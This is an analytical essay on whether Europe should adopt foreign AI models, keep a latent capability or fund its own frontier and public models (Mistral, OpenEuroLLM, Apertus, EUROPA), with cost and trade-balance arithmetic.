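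European customers can also be a disadvantage, since slow German buyers seem to have held Aleph Alpha back. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, is trying to get companies to move faster. On 30 November he gave von der Leyen a plan called "Europe’s industrial AI opportunity", which aims to take AI from research to use in months instead of years. The plan is non-binding, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Snabe had intended to deliver an ordinary report in March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait. He concluded that Europe was far behind in developing AI but could still gain a lot from using it, and that it had 12 to 18 months to act.

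Even so, Snabe does not want Europe to rely entirely on others, and the official plan for adopting AI includes building some of it. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he recommends raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030, setting up a European chip design house, and developing European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

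### What €1 billion would buy

Supporters of adoption say that Europe can't afford to do everything. The *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) says that governments face "clear fiscal choices", though it also describes Europe's savings as a "rich pool" and calls for more appetite for risk. So some of the money exists, but its owners are reluctant to invest it in young companies.

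Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a fully European digital "stack" would take $300 billion and a decade, and infer that building sovereign models from scratch is untenable. That inference is hasty, because a stack includes much more than models, and Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips with far less money.

For a rough comparison, suppose someone has €1 billion to spend over five years. The comparison treats a euro as a dollar, since its other assumptions are much rougher.

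**Adoption.** The money could buy AI tools for organisations like the 2,000-official ministry. At list prices, an AI assistant and file search would cost the ministry $688,000 a year, plus $695,000 once for consultants and file preparation. That makes $4.1 million over five years, so €1 billion would cover about 240 such organisations, or 480,000 people. If each person costs the employer €60,000 a year and works 1,760 hours, the spending pays for itself once AI saves each of them 12 hours a year. Saving each person an hour a week for 44 weeks a year would be worth €3.6 billion over the five years, if they spent all that time on equally useful work. If they spent only a quarter of it that way, the gain would be €0.9 billion, slightly less than the cost.

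**Catching up.** €1 billion would train five models, or one a year for five years, at $200 million each, the top of the earlier estimate with operating costs included. That would leave nothing for sales staff, and keeping up with the frontier probably costs more each year. To earn the money back at a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, the developer would need to sell 2,000 trillion tokens. An official in the example ministry uses 24 million a year, so the developer would need almost 17 million such users throughout the five years. Programmers whose AI agents work all day use far more tokens than officials looking up files, so a developer selling to them would need far fewer users.

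On these assumptions, spending the money on adoption looks much safer, but the comparison overstates its advantage. If an assistant returned more than three times its cost, most employers would buy one without help. A subsidy adds only the adoption that would not have happened without it, which is likely to be in the organisations where AI is hardest to use. The estimate for catching up also includes only what the developer earns from tokens and leaves out the value of having a supplier under European control.

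The answer also depends on who is spending the billion. A government can count an hour saved in a hospital as a return, whoever benefits. The €3.6 billion would go to the employers, so to make money from adoption, an investor would have to own something they pay for, such as a platform or an application.

The two choices also overlap. The example uses Mistral's assistant at Mistral's price, so a government that paid for adoption could be bringing customers to a European developer.

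### AI latency as a middle position

Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute accept most of the economic argument for adoption, but they object that adoption leaves Europe without a fallback if a crisis disrupts its access to the best foreign models. They therefore propose "AI latency", which means keeping the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly, without building one now.

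They take the term from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but its civilian nuclear industry, stocks of separated plutonium and engineers would let it make them fairly fast. For AI, they want a coalition of willing countries, including Britain, to put five things in place:

- a permanent laboratory that distils and adapts the leading open-weight models, much as Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme has done with Llama and Qwen
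- good specialist datasets, and enough shared computing power on the coalition's own soil for serious pretraining
- people who know every stage of making a model, from preparing the data to checking its safety
- governments that buy some open-source software and regularly practise switching from one model supplier to another
- an agreed trigger, such as sudden export restrictions, for building a full-scale model.

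The proposal has an advantage over an ordinary emergency reserve, because the same engineers could adapt models for European companies when there is no emergency. Practice at switching would also help a government bargain with its suppliers, even if no crisis came.

The nuclear comparison is weaker on how long the capability lasts. Plutonium keeps for decades, whereas Mistral's previous flagship was out of date within a year, and a team's knowledge of how to train such models probably goes out of date almost as fast. A laboratory that mainly adapts other people's models would get little practice at the hardest part, pretraining a large model from scratch. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest that Germany could contribute its Sovereign Tech Agency, but they praise it for maintaining software, which is a quite different skill from pretraining.

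For France they suggest Mistral, which has the skill because it keeps training and selling large models. Latency would then depend on Mistral's investors continuing to fund the kind of models Europe had decided not to build.

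## The case for building frontier models in Europe

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wants Europe to keep building frontier models, not just preserve the ability to build them. In "Build or surrender", an essay he published on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026, he warned that leaving such models to the United States and China would bring economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations" (quoted in Constantin). He had argued much of this under oath in May before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

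Mensch makes three separate claims:

- The owner of a closed model decides what it costs, what customers may do with it and which versions stay available.
- Companies will spend on AI part of what they now spend on wages, so a Europe that imports its models will run up a large trade deficit.
- A region that builds only applications gets the least valuable part of the business.

He could be right about one and wrong about the others.

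### Who sets the terms

Mensch compares AI with the internet, where Europe built applications and left the platforms to others. But a closed model has an owner, unlike the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Mistral-Chef*, Mensch also argues that a state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it uses, and rely on keeping access to them. Mensch cites an American lab that suspended access to its strongest models in June.

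There is some evidence that suppliers of ordinary software can raise prices on European customers. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) surveyed 54 chief information officers, whose cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by up to 51% when a contract came up for renewal. Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy these services, commissioned the study, and some of the increase may come from using more software. Models should also be easier to replace than an office program that thousands of employees have learned. Cornelißen advises companies to write their code, prompts and tests so that they work with any supplier's model, and to choose a substitute in advance, which they can do whether or not Europe has a frontier lab.

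Mensch also says that closed labs learn too much about their customers. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* describes another LinkedIn post in which he claims that some labs use what they learn to go after their most successful customers. If so, a company should run its models on its own machines, but those models could come from anywhere.

Open-weight models weaken this part of the case, because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, or raise its price. The German search engine Ecosia used to be a Mistral customer. According to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, it switched to the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs.

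"Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," Mensch replies in the essay. Someone else decides what the next version can do, when it appears and under what licence. Cornelißen agrees, and notes that the developers of Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash attach conditions to their licences and can change them in the next version. But he applies the same test to Mistral, which announced Large 4 on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month without naming a licence. Its customers also had to wait for the developer to decide. He writes that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as much someone else's as one from San Francisco, though the legal framework is better.

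Mensch's reply is correct, but the danger he describes would take effect more slowly. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Ecosia would keep its current models and gradually fall behind. A search engine could tolerate that for a year, but a team defending a power grid against the newest attacks might not be able to. His claim about control is therefore strong for closed models and for work that needs the latest capabilities, but much weaker for everything else.

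### From wages to tokens

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's own use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its payroll. He expects all of Europe to reach that level in three to four years, and he put the spending at about €1 trillion a year. If Europe bought the technology abroad, he said, its trade deficit would grow by the same amount, and the money would pay for research elsewhere.

Later in the hearing he gave an estimate eight times larger. He assumed €10,000 of AI per person per year, which he equated with a kilowatt of chips each, or 400 gigawatts for Europe. He said building that capacity would cost 20 trillion and bring in about 8 trillion a year, "revenues that could go to the United States". The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so this estimate would mean spending over 40% of it on tokens. The earlier €1 trillion estimate, nearly 6% of the economy, is the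 one worth testing.

Even that extrapolates from one company with 1,000 employees. Mensch acknowledged that Mistral adopts AI faster than other companies because it makes the technology. Most EU companies were not using AI at all in 2025, and many Europeans are nurses, drivers or builders, so a language model can do only a small part of their work. Jarek Kutylowski has observed that companies are moving money from engineers' salaries to AI models, which supports Mensch, but software engineering is one of the occupations where AI has advanced the most.

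A large import bill would also not necessarily make Europe poorer. A company that pays €10,000 for tokens and saves €20,000 of work is better off wherever the tokens come from. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* makes this objection with the example of Google, which earned a lot in Europe while Europeans got Search, Maps and Gmail. It adds that poorer economies have always caught up by importing technology.

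A region can also run a deficit in one category and a surplus overall. The euro area had a current account surplus of €419 billion in 2024 despite buying American software. But €1 trillion of new imports would be more than twice that surplus. Europe would have to export more or buy less of something else, and if the euro fell in the process, other imports would cost more. The new imports could therefore hurt Europe's economy, but by less than the full €1 trillion.

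Mensch's argument about bargaining is better. He told the deputies that exporting goods gives the EU something to negotiate with, and that a region importing all its digital services would have no such leverage over its suppliers. Governments therefore have a reason to care where models come from, even if the companies that buy them do not.

### What the €260 billion counts

Mensch writes in the essay that European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. The figure comes from Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), another study that Cigref commissioned. It came up so often at the French inquiry that the chairman asked Cigref's head to explain the method, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026).

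Asterès, a French economics consultancy, found the official trade data unusable. For tax reasons, American technology companies book much of their business in Ireland, so the EU appears to have a $225 billion surplus in computer services. The consultancy instead interviewed the chief information officers of six large French companies and calculated as follows:

1. Large companies spend about 2.2% of their revenue on cloud and software. Asterès assumed half that share for small and medium-sized ones, which gave €66 billion for France.
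2. France accounts for about 16% of the EU economy, so EU companies spend about €400 billion.
3. About 83% of that, or €330 billion, goes to American companies.
4. About 80% of the value of those services is created in the United States, which leaves €264 billion.

Mensch slightly misdescribes the number. By this estimate, companies pay American providers €330 billion, of which 80%, or €264 billion, benefits the American economy. Asterès calls the 80% its least certain input. It checked its €400 billion figure for the European market against other estimates, which run from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same percentages to those estimates would give a final figure between about €200 billion and €365 billion. The estimate leaves out households and public authorities, so the total for Europe would be higher.

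The dependence is large, but the study covers cloud services and software of every kind, so it offers little evidence about AI models. A witness told the Assemblée nationale that only a third of the money is spent on cloud services. A European frontier model would not replace a company's accounting system or databases.

Mensch answers that European companies can use AI to enter the rest of the market. He told the deputies that storage and virtual machines earn thin margins, so a European company that starts there will never grow large enough to compete. One that starts with AI, where margins are high, can use the profits to add the simpler services later. The plan is plausible, but it depends on AI margins staying high.

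### Where €100 of AI spending would go

A European model would still run on American chips. Mensch himself asked whether Europe could compete without depending on foreign companies, and answered "obviously not". Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, likewise describes Mistral as relying on American technology to try to reach the frontier.

His cost figures allow a rough estimate of how much money would stay in Europe. He said that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion a year and can bring in about $20 billion from selling tokens, a gross margin of 50%. Electricity is about 10% of the cost. If a European company spends €100 on tokens, €50 is margin and €5 pays for power. The estimate assumes that 80% of the remaining €45, or €36, goes on chips and other equipment from abroad, and that the last €9 pays for buildings, cooling and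 staff in Europe.

Training also needs chips, so if the developer spends half its margin on computing for training, and that money is split the same way, another €18 leaves Europe. The last row of the table assumes that a European host runs a free foreign model and charges €10 above its costs, because it has no training to pay for.

| What the company buys | Bill | Leaves Europe | Stays in Europe |
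|---|---|---|---|
| American model, run in the US | €100 | €100 | €0 |
| American model, run in Europe | €100 | €86 | €14 |
| European model, before training costs | €100 | €36 | €64 |
| European model, with training costs | €100 | €54 | €46 |
| Foreign open-weight model, European host | €60 | €36 | €24 |

Mensch is right that the model's origin matters. Replacing an American model run in Europe with a European one would keep an extra €32 to €50 of every €100 in the European economy. The true figure could be somewhat lower because some of the profit belongs to foreign shareholders, or higher because chip makers spend some of their revenue on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

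But using the free foreign model sends no more money abroad than using the European one, and less once training is included. The customer also has €40 left to spend on something else. Anyone concerned only with the trade balance would therefore do well to follow Ecosia and run Chinese models on European servers. This advantage depends on developers continuing to give away good models and letting others sell access to them, so Mensch's point about who controls the next version applies here too.

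The amounts are also small beside the problem Mensch describes. If Europe spent €1 trillion a year on AI and every model were European, €360–540 billion would still leave Europe, more than the €264 billion in the Asterès study. Mistral aims for one gigawatt of computing by 2029, which on Mensch's figures could serve about $20 billion of demand, or 2% of the trillion. He told the deputies that this target was not enough, and that Europe had about two years to invest hundreds of billions before American companies took France's spare electricity.

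### Leftovers

On 20 October Mensch told a European technology talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models. The figures he gave in May don't show this. He said that 90% of the value would go elsewhere if Europe supplied only the electricity, which is a good argument against only hosting American data centres, but that figure doesn't measure how much an application company can earn.

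Legora, the legal software company, runs entirely on bought models and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to the Huxiu commentary. Investors evidently don't think it is getting inferior models. But its chief executive, Max Junestrand, conceded that getting the newest models later than American competitors would "of course" be a disadvantage.

Kutylowski thinks an application company should not rely on others for its model. "We need our own models, and we need the whole value chain of AI," he told Politico, because otherwise Europe would leave much of the value to someone else. DeepL trains its own translation models, so it doesn't have to pay part of each subscription to a supplier that might also compete with it. This is a good reason for a company to own the model its product depends on, but a weaker reason to build a frontier model, since a translation model doesn't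 need to prove theorems or write software.

The same worry applies to factories. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, calls the suggestion that European industry can thrive by integrating frontier models "as dangerous as it is deliberate". She mainly objects to the terms, because she thinks that people who call access to these models essential would have Europe offer almost anything for it, including energy and permitting incentives for hyperscalers. That is a reason to refuse a bad deal, but it doesn't by itself show that Europe should build a frontier model.

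Mensch himself used to place the value elsewhere. AI Productivity's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch* summarises a podcast interview in which he called foundation models commodities. He said that about ten labs knew how to build them, that techniques spread freely between teams and that nobody could keep a lasting lead. Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026) reports him saying at Davos in January 2026 that the value lay in adapting models to a business and controlling how they run. Jonas Andrulis said something similar when he turned Aleph Alpha towards its platform.

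If ten labs sell much the same thing, customers can leave one that raises its prices, and the profit probably goes to whoever adapts the model, the part of the business Mensch now calls leftovers. In May, he still held that the labs' models were much alike, telling the deputies that models' ability to find security flaws was rising at every lab at the same time.

He can partly reconcile the two positions. He likes to compare AI with electricity, and a country may want its own power stations even though electricity is interchangeable. Adapting a model deeply also requires access to its weights, and he told the deputies that Mistral has to train large models itself to know what is in them. These points support the argument about security but not the claim about value, because producers of commodities rarely keep gross margins of 50% for long.

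The Huxiu commentary suggests that both views could be right, but for different markets. Models for email and customer service are becoming alike, while those for cyberdefence or scientific discovery are more like weapons, which governments restrict. If so, Mensch is right about the most capable models and Junestrand about the rest. But most companies' needs today, like a ministry's file search, fall in the cheaper market, and a European developer would have to sell there too to cover its costs.

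### What the founders and scientists asked for

On the day Mensch published his essay, a group of 59 European entrepreneurs, scientists and business leaders sent an open letter to EU leaders. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) warns that Europe has far less money and computing power than its competitors and falls further behind every quarter. The signatories want the following, among other things:

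- a single set of company rules valid in every member state, with common treatment of employee stock options
- pension and insurance money for growing European companies, and governments as their anchor customers
- a dedicated allocation for AI in the EU budget for 2028–2034, with current EU IT budgets going to European AI providers in the meantime
- well-funded research institutions for AI, modelled on the existing ELLIS Institutes.

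None of these requests is for a European frontier model, and the budget request gives no figure, only "a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". Someone who agreed with von der Leyen about using other people's models could support nearly all of the requests. The letter shows broad support for spending more on European AI, but it is weak evidence that European founders and scientists agree with Mensch about what to build.

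### Who benefits and who pays

Some of Mensch's proposals would directly help Mistral, which sells the models he urges Europe to buy. He asked the deputies to concentrate public demand on AI, where he says Europe is strong. In its policy playbook, Mistral calls for Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI". This conflict of interest is a reason to check his numbers, so the gap between €1 trillion and €8 trillion matters.

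The problem for an investor is that most of the benefits would go to people who do not pay for the model. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, replied to Mensch's essay that a frontier lab is where young researchers learn how the technology works, and that its former employees go on to found companies. He added that robots need the same infrastructure and insights as language models. Much of what researchers learn in a lab, such as how to keep thousands of chips working together or rescue a failing training run, never appears in published papers. All of this would be valuable to Europe, but when an engineer leaves to start a company, the lab's shareholders usually get nothing from the new business.

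Mistral's founders trained at DeepMind and at Meta's lab in Paris, so foreign companies can also provide some of this training. But the Huxiu commentary argues that a foreign company can close its branch at any time and keeps its most valuable knowledge at headquarters.

A European model could also hold down American prices without selling much itself. The commentary compares such a model to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though the American GPS was free. Galileo was late, over budget and once out of service for days, but because of it Europe no longer has to accept whatever terms the United States sets for navigation. Similarly, a bank could use Mistral as an alternative when negotiating a better price with an American lab, without ever becoming a Mistral customer. Mistral would earn nothing from that bank, whereas Galileo didn't depend on such revenue because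 European taxpayers had paid for it.

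## The case for publicly funded European models

Supporters of public funding would treat AI models much as Europe treated Galileo, its satellite navigation system. They argue that a model may be worth its cost even if it never earns a profit, provided that researchers learn from it, it works in a language that commercial developers neglect, or it gives governments an alternative to foreign suppliers.

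OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, research centres and companies with EU funding, released its first model in early December 2026. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Prelude 9B* that anyone hoping for a European chat assistant will be disappointed. Prelude is a base model, meaning it has not yet had post-training. The group promises a dialogue version within weeks.

### Benefits that the developer cannot charge for

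The basic argument for public funding comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who concluded in 1962 that governments, or other bodies that don't need a profit, should finance research. Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to share. A company that charges for it shuts out people who could have used it, but the company can't pay for the work if it gives the knowledge away. Open-weight models fit this description well because they cost almost nothing to copy.

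In the condition for training a model, where the developer's margin on all its sales must cover the training cost F, a government can also count B, the benefit to people who don't pay the developer for it:

(p − c) × U + B ≥ F

Suppose a small country has 100,000 officials who each use 24 million tokens a year, like those in the ministry example. At a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, a developer would earn $12 a year from each official, or $3.6 million over three years. If a model that wrote the national language well cost $5 million to train, no company would make it for this market. But if it saved each official two hours of corrections a year, at $15 an hour, the country would gain $9 million over the same three years.

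B includes only the improvement over what people would have had anyway. If a free foreign model wrote the language equally well after one year, the gain would fall to $3 million, and the government would have done better to wait. A cheaper option might be to publish a large, clean collection of text in the language. This could help every developer in the world improve their models, although the government would depend on them to use the text.

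The purpose also determines what kind of model to fund. Researchers need the training data, the code and saved copies from different stages of training so they can check, for example, whether a test's questions appeared in the training data. A public service needs a finished assistant that is safe to use. A model meant to provide bargaining power must be good enough that customers could credibly switch to it. A small base model with complete documentation can be excellent for research without affecting what an American lab charges.

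### Five programmes

Prelude can be compared with Switzerland's Apertus, the Dutch GPT-NL, Latvia's TildeOpen, and EUROPA, which a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is planning.

| Programme | Money | Computing | Model | Languages | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, Italy | 9 billion parameters, December 2026 | 35 | Weights, code, logs and most of the data |
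| Apertus | CHF 20 million for a wider research programme | Up to 4,096 GPUs on Alps, Switzerland | 8 and 70 billion, September 2025 | Over 1,000 | Weights, code and data recipes |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | Snellius, Netherlands | Trained from scratch | Mainly Dutch and English | Under licence, with fees for professional use |
| TildeOpen | Part of a €1 million prize | About 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Finland | 30 billion, September 2025 | 34 | Weights |
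| EUROPA | Prize mainly in computing time | Up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing for a year | About 500 billion, expected in 2027 | 24 | Open-source release promised |

The OpenEuroLLM budget reported in Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026) covers the whole project, not just Prelude. The final training run probably took only a small part of it. Training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training nine billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take 1,024 of Leonardo's chips about 50 days at 40% of their top speed. At 2025 rental prices, the computing would cost $2.5–4.3 million, probably less because the chips are old. The project also has to pay for researchers, data preparation and experiments.

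Prelude is more open than most open-weight models. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists the training code, logs and intermediate copies of the model among the published material, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The data from the last phase of training are still to be published. Cornelißen sees this openness as a real advantage for companies that must check where a model's training data came from and whether its use was legal.

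Prelude is less European in content than the OpenEuroLLM name suggests. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its training mix, which leaves about two trillion tokens for the other 34 languages together. Apertus used three times as much text in languages other than English, about 40% of its 15 trillion tokens. Prelude also closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a Chinese model, and much of its English data comes from American collections. Reusing published work saves money, but researchers would have had much of this material without OpenEuroLLM. The project's main contributions are its coverage of European languages and its full record of how the team trained the model.

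GPT-NL's developers put more weight on the legal origin of their data. They are the research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs computing for Dutch universities. They train the model only on text they have permission to use, and Dutch news publishers agreed to supply their archives in return for a share of the licence income. This limits the amount of training text, but the project could show governments how much it costs to build a model using only text obtained with permission.

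TildeOpen came out of an earlier EU competition. LUMI, the Finnish supercomputing centre, reports that four start-ups shared the €1 million prize and eight million hours of computing. One of them, the Riga language technology company Tilde, used its share to train TildeOpen, which gives extra weight to smaller European languages.

### What EUROPA's prize can train

EUROPA is the only one of the five that aims for the frontier. The European Commission opened a competition to fund a single project in February 2026 (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose the consortium led by Domyn, which describes itself as a supplier of sovereign AI for highly regulated industries (Domyn, 2026). The consortium includes two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation. According to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), the planned model will have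 about 500 billion parameters, and the prize is a year's use of up to 2.5% of the computing power of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing network.

A rough calculation suggests that the prize provides useful but limited computing power. EuroHPC's four largest established machines have about 54,000 GPUs, so the prize's 2.5% share is about 1,350, worth $24–41 million a year at 2025 rental prices. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs. If EUROPA used all 500 billion parameters for every token, the prize would be enough to train it on only about four trillion tokens, fewer than half as many as were used for Prelude. If it used about 50 billion parameters per token, as Large 4 does, it could be trained on ten times as many tokens. The consortium therefore needs a design like Mistral's or more computing power from elsewhere.

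Domyn gained some recent experience with Domyn Edge, a four-billion-parameter model trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens and released on 20 October. But EUROPA is 125 times the size of Domyn Edge, and keeping a training run stable is much harder at that scale. 观察者网 reported in October that the consortium was already training its large model.

### Scores in European languages

The case for public models is strongest for the smallest languages. The Apertus team tested its larger model on Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak, and found that it translated between Romansh and German better than Llama 3.3, an American open-weight model of the same size. Commercial developers have little reason to collect Romansh text because so few people speak it.

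Tilde's paper, *TildeOpen LLM*, reports something similar for Baltic, Finno-Ugric and Slavic languages. Its model understood and wrote them better than other open-weight models did, and human reviewers found up to ten times fewer language errors in its texts than in those of leading competitors. Tilde tested its own model, so these results deserve some caution. Public services also need correct answers as well as correct grammar, and an official asking about a building permit would probably accept a clumsy sentence if the model had found the right rule.

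The public models do less well on general ability. In the Apertus team's evaluation, its large base model averaged 67.5% across a set of general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 and 69.8% for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, both of similar size. That is a good result for a university project, but both foreign models were about a year old when Apertus appeared, and their developers had already released newer ones.

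OpenEuroLLM reports that Prelude consistently ranks among the strongest of the open models tested on multilingual benchmarks, and that in English it is "broadly competitive with other fully open models at similar scale". The English comparison leaves out models whose developers publish the weights but not the data, which include most of the strongest ones. A ministry choosing an assistant has to consider those models too, although a researcher who needs the data can ignore them.

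### Who uses them

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, offered Apertus to its business customers from the start. In Poland, the government chose the PLLuM family of models for the assistant in its mObywatel app, which citizens use for identity documents and official services. Some of the PLLuM models are adaptations of Llama and Mistral models, so Poland could improve the models' Polish and add knowledge of its public administration without paying to pretrain every model from scratch. This is strong evidence that public services can benefit from public money for models, but weaker evidence that each country needs its own model.

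Prelude is not yet ready for this use. OpenEuroLLM says that the model has no safety filtering and that developers should not deploy it as a chatbot without further training. A finished version could appeal to the ministry with 2,000 officials. A model of this size fits on one GPU, which would cost $18,000–31,000 a year to rent, compared with $40,000 for tokens from Large 4. The saving would depend on whether the small model found the right files and whether one GPU could handle the load at busy times.

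Download counts are a poor guide to the value of publicly funded models. A company whose servers download a model at every restart can add thousands of downloads, while an agency that downloads it once and serves a whole country adds one. It would be more useful to know how many organisations still use a model after six months and what they would otherwise have used.

According to 葉, Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, thinks Europe has the technical resources for advanced AI but needs more investment and has to persuade its own companies to use European systems. Persuading them is difficult for a public programme that releases free weights, because it cannot lower the price any further. Ecosia left Mistral for Chinese models that were also free to download.

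### New money and promises of money

The EU is spending far more on computers than on models. On 30 July 2026 it opened a call for seven large AI computing centres (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). About €10 billion of the planned €30 billion would be public money. The winning bidders would still have to raise the other €20 billion from private investors.

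Even the full €30 billion would buy a modest amount of computing by the standards of the leading labs. Arthur Mensch's estimate implies a cost of 50 billion per gigawatt, so the money would build about 0.6 gigawatts across all seven sites. Mistral alone is aiming for one gigawatt, and Anthropic's computing contracts are worth about 20 times as much as the EU plan.

A smaller project is further along, since its buyers have committed the money and placed the order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland. The American company AMD will supply the AI chips, and the cooling and the network between the chips will be European.

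On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the Commission announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, plus public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, which presumably includes the value of that computing time, and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. The private money averages €160 million a year, over ten times OpenEuroLLM's annual budget. That could pay for serious research, but it is less than the cost of one top 2025 training run at the high end of the estimates.

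Eight companies made a broader promise at the same Paris summit, which the French president and the Dutch prime minister presented on 3 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* names Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Their projects include:

- European computing capacity for advanced models, from Mistral and ASML
- large chip design centres, from BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML
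- AI models for designing and testing vehicles, from BMW, Mistral and Siemens
- AI to help develop low-emission aircraft, from Airbus and Mistral.

The French presidency says these projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to the European economy by 2030–2035, or about 0.8% of its present size. This is an estimate of economic benefit, not a spending commitment. Hürriyet Daily News gives no budget for the eight companies' projects. It reports that another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, but these are best treated as proposals until the companies sign contracts.

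The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is at an even earlier stage. The Commission is preparing it to invest in companies and projects in AI, chips and satellite connections. Equity would suit a company like Mistral better than a research grant, because the public would own shares and could recover some of its money. But a fund that needs a return can't easily pay for work on languages with few speakers, such as Romansh.

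### Small budgets and slow releases

The main criticism of these programmes is that they divide too little money among too many projects and take too long. OpenEuroLLM's budget comes to less than €2 million for each of its about 20 partners over three years, enough for perhaps six researchers each. It started in February 2025 and took 22 months to release a base model. In that time Mistral released Large 3 and then replaced it with Large 4.

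The programmes also duplicate work. OpenEuroLLM, Apertus and Tilde have each had to collect text, build a tokenizer and learn how to keep a large training run going. Some of this duplication is useful, because the teams can compare methods and they publish enough for others to reuse. But experienced people are scarce, and the same institutions work on several projects. Fraunhofer's institute for intelligent analysis belongs to both OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA, and Aleph Alpha is a partner in OpenEuroLLM and is also preparing to build large models with Cohere.

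The Commission seems to have accepted part of the criticism. Its earlier competition divided the prize among four start-ups, while the 2026 competition chose one winner. EFAI, another European laboratory working on frontier models, arrived less than six months after that decision. The winner and EFAI could share data and staff, or they could compete for both.

Supporters argue that public projects should not be judged as rivals of commercial labs. This is a fair point about OpenEuroLLM, which offers Prelude as a foundation for research and further training. Like a physics laboratory, such a project can succeed without selling anything. A doctoral student who learns to train a model on Leonardo may later do so at a European company, and a model a year behind the frontier is still useful for studying how models learn Finnish.

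Language coverage is a much weaker defence of EUROPA. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) calls the project a "frontier AI model", and the Commission wants it to strengthen Europe's ability to develop advanced AI. Its competitors are therefore the open-weight models that European companies can download in 2027, including Mistral's. If EUROPA is clearly worse than those models at German and French, its benefit will have to come from the smaller official languages, such as Maltese and Estonian. A 500-billion-parameter model is an expensive way to support those languages, and many of the public bodies that need them would struggle to run it.

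## What it costs to train a competitive model and stay competitive

Pretraining Mistral Large 4 probably took about $10 million of computing, which is less than Aleph Alpha paid its staff in 2024. Staying competitive costs far more, because the developer also has to pay for experiments before the run, reinforcement learning after it, the staff who do both, and the next model. Jonas Andrulis's argument that a model is not a business depends on this larger cost.

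### The arithmetic of a training run

The computing cost of a run is roughly

cost = (6 × N × D) ÷ (S × 3,600) × P

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D the number of tokens in the training text, S the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and P the price of one chip for an hour. Dividing by 3,600 turns seconds into hours.

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the chip multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule slightly underestimates the total because it ignores the work of comparing each token with the ones before it.

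Mistral has published an N of 49 billion for Large 4. The other values are assumptions: 30 trillion tokens, 10¹⁵ (a million billion) useful operations per second, and $4 per chip-hour.

1. The run needs 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that takes 2.45 million chip-hours.
3. At $4 each, those hours cost $9.8 million.

The run would take 27 days on the 3,800 chips that Mistral used. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* that Mistral didn't say how long it actually took. Deutscher also interprets each of the 3,800 as a unit containing two GPUs. If that is right, the run would take half as long, but the number of chip-hours and the cost would stay the same.

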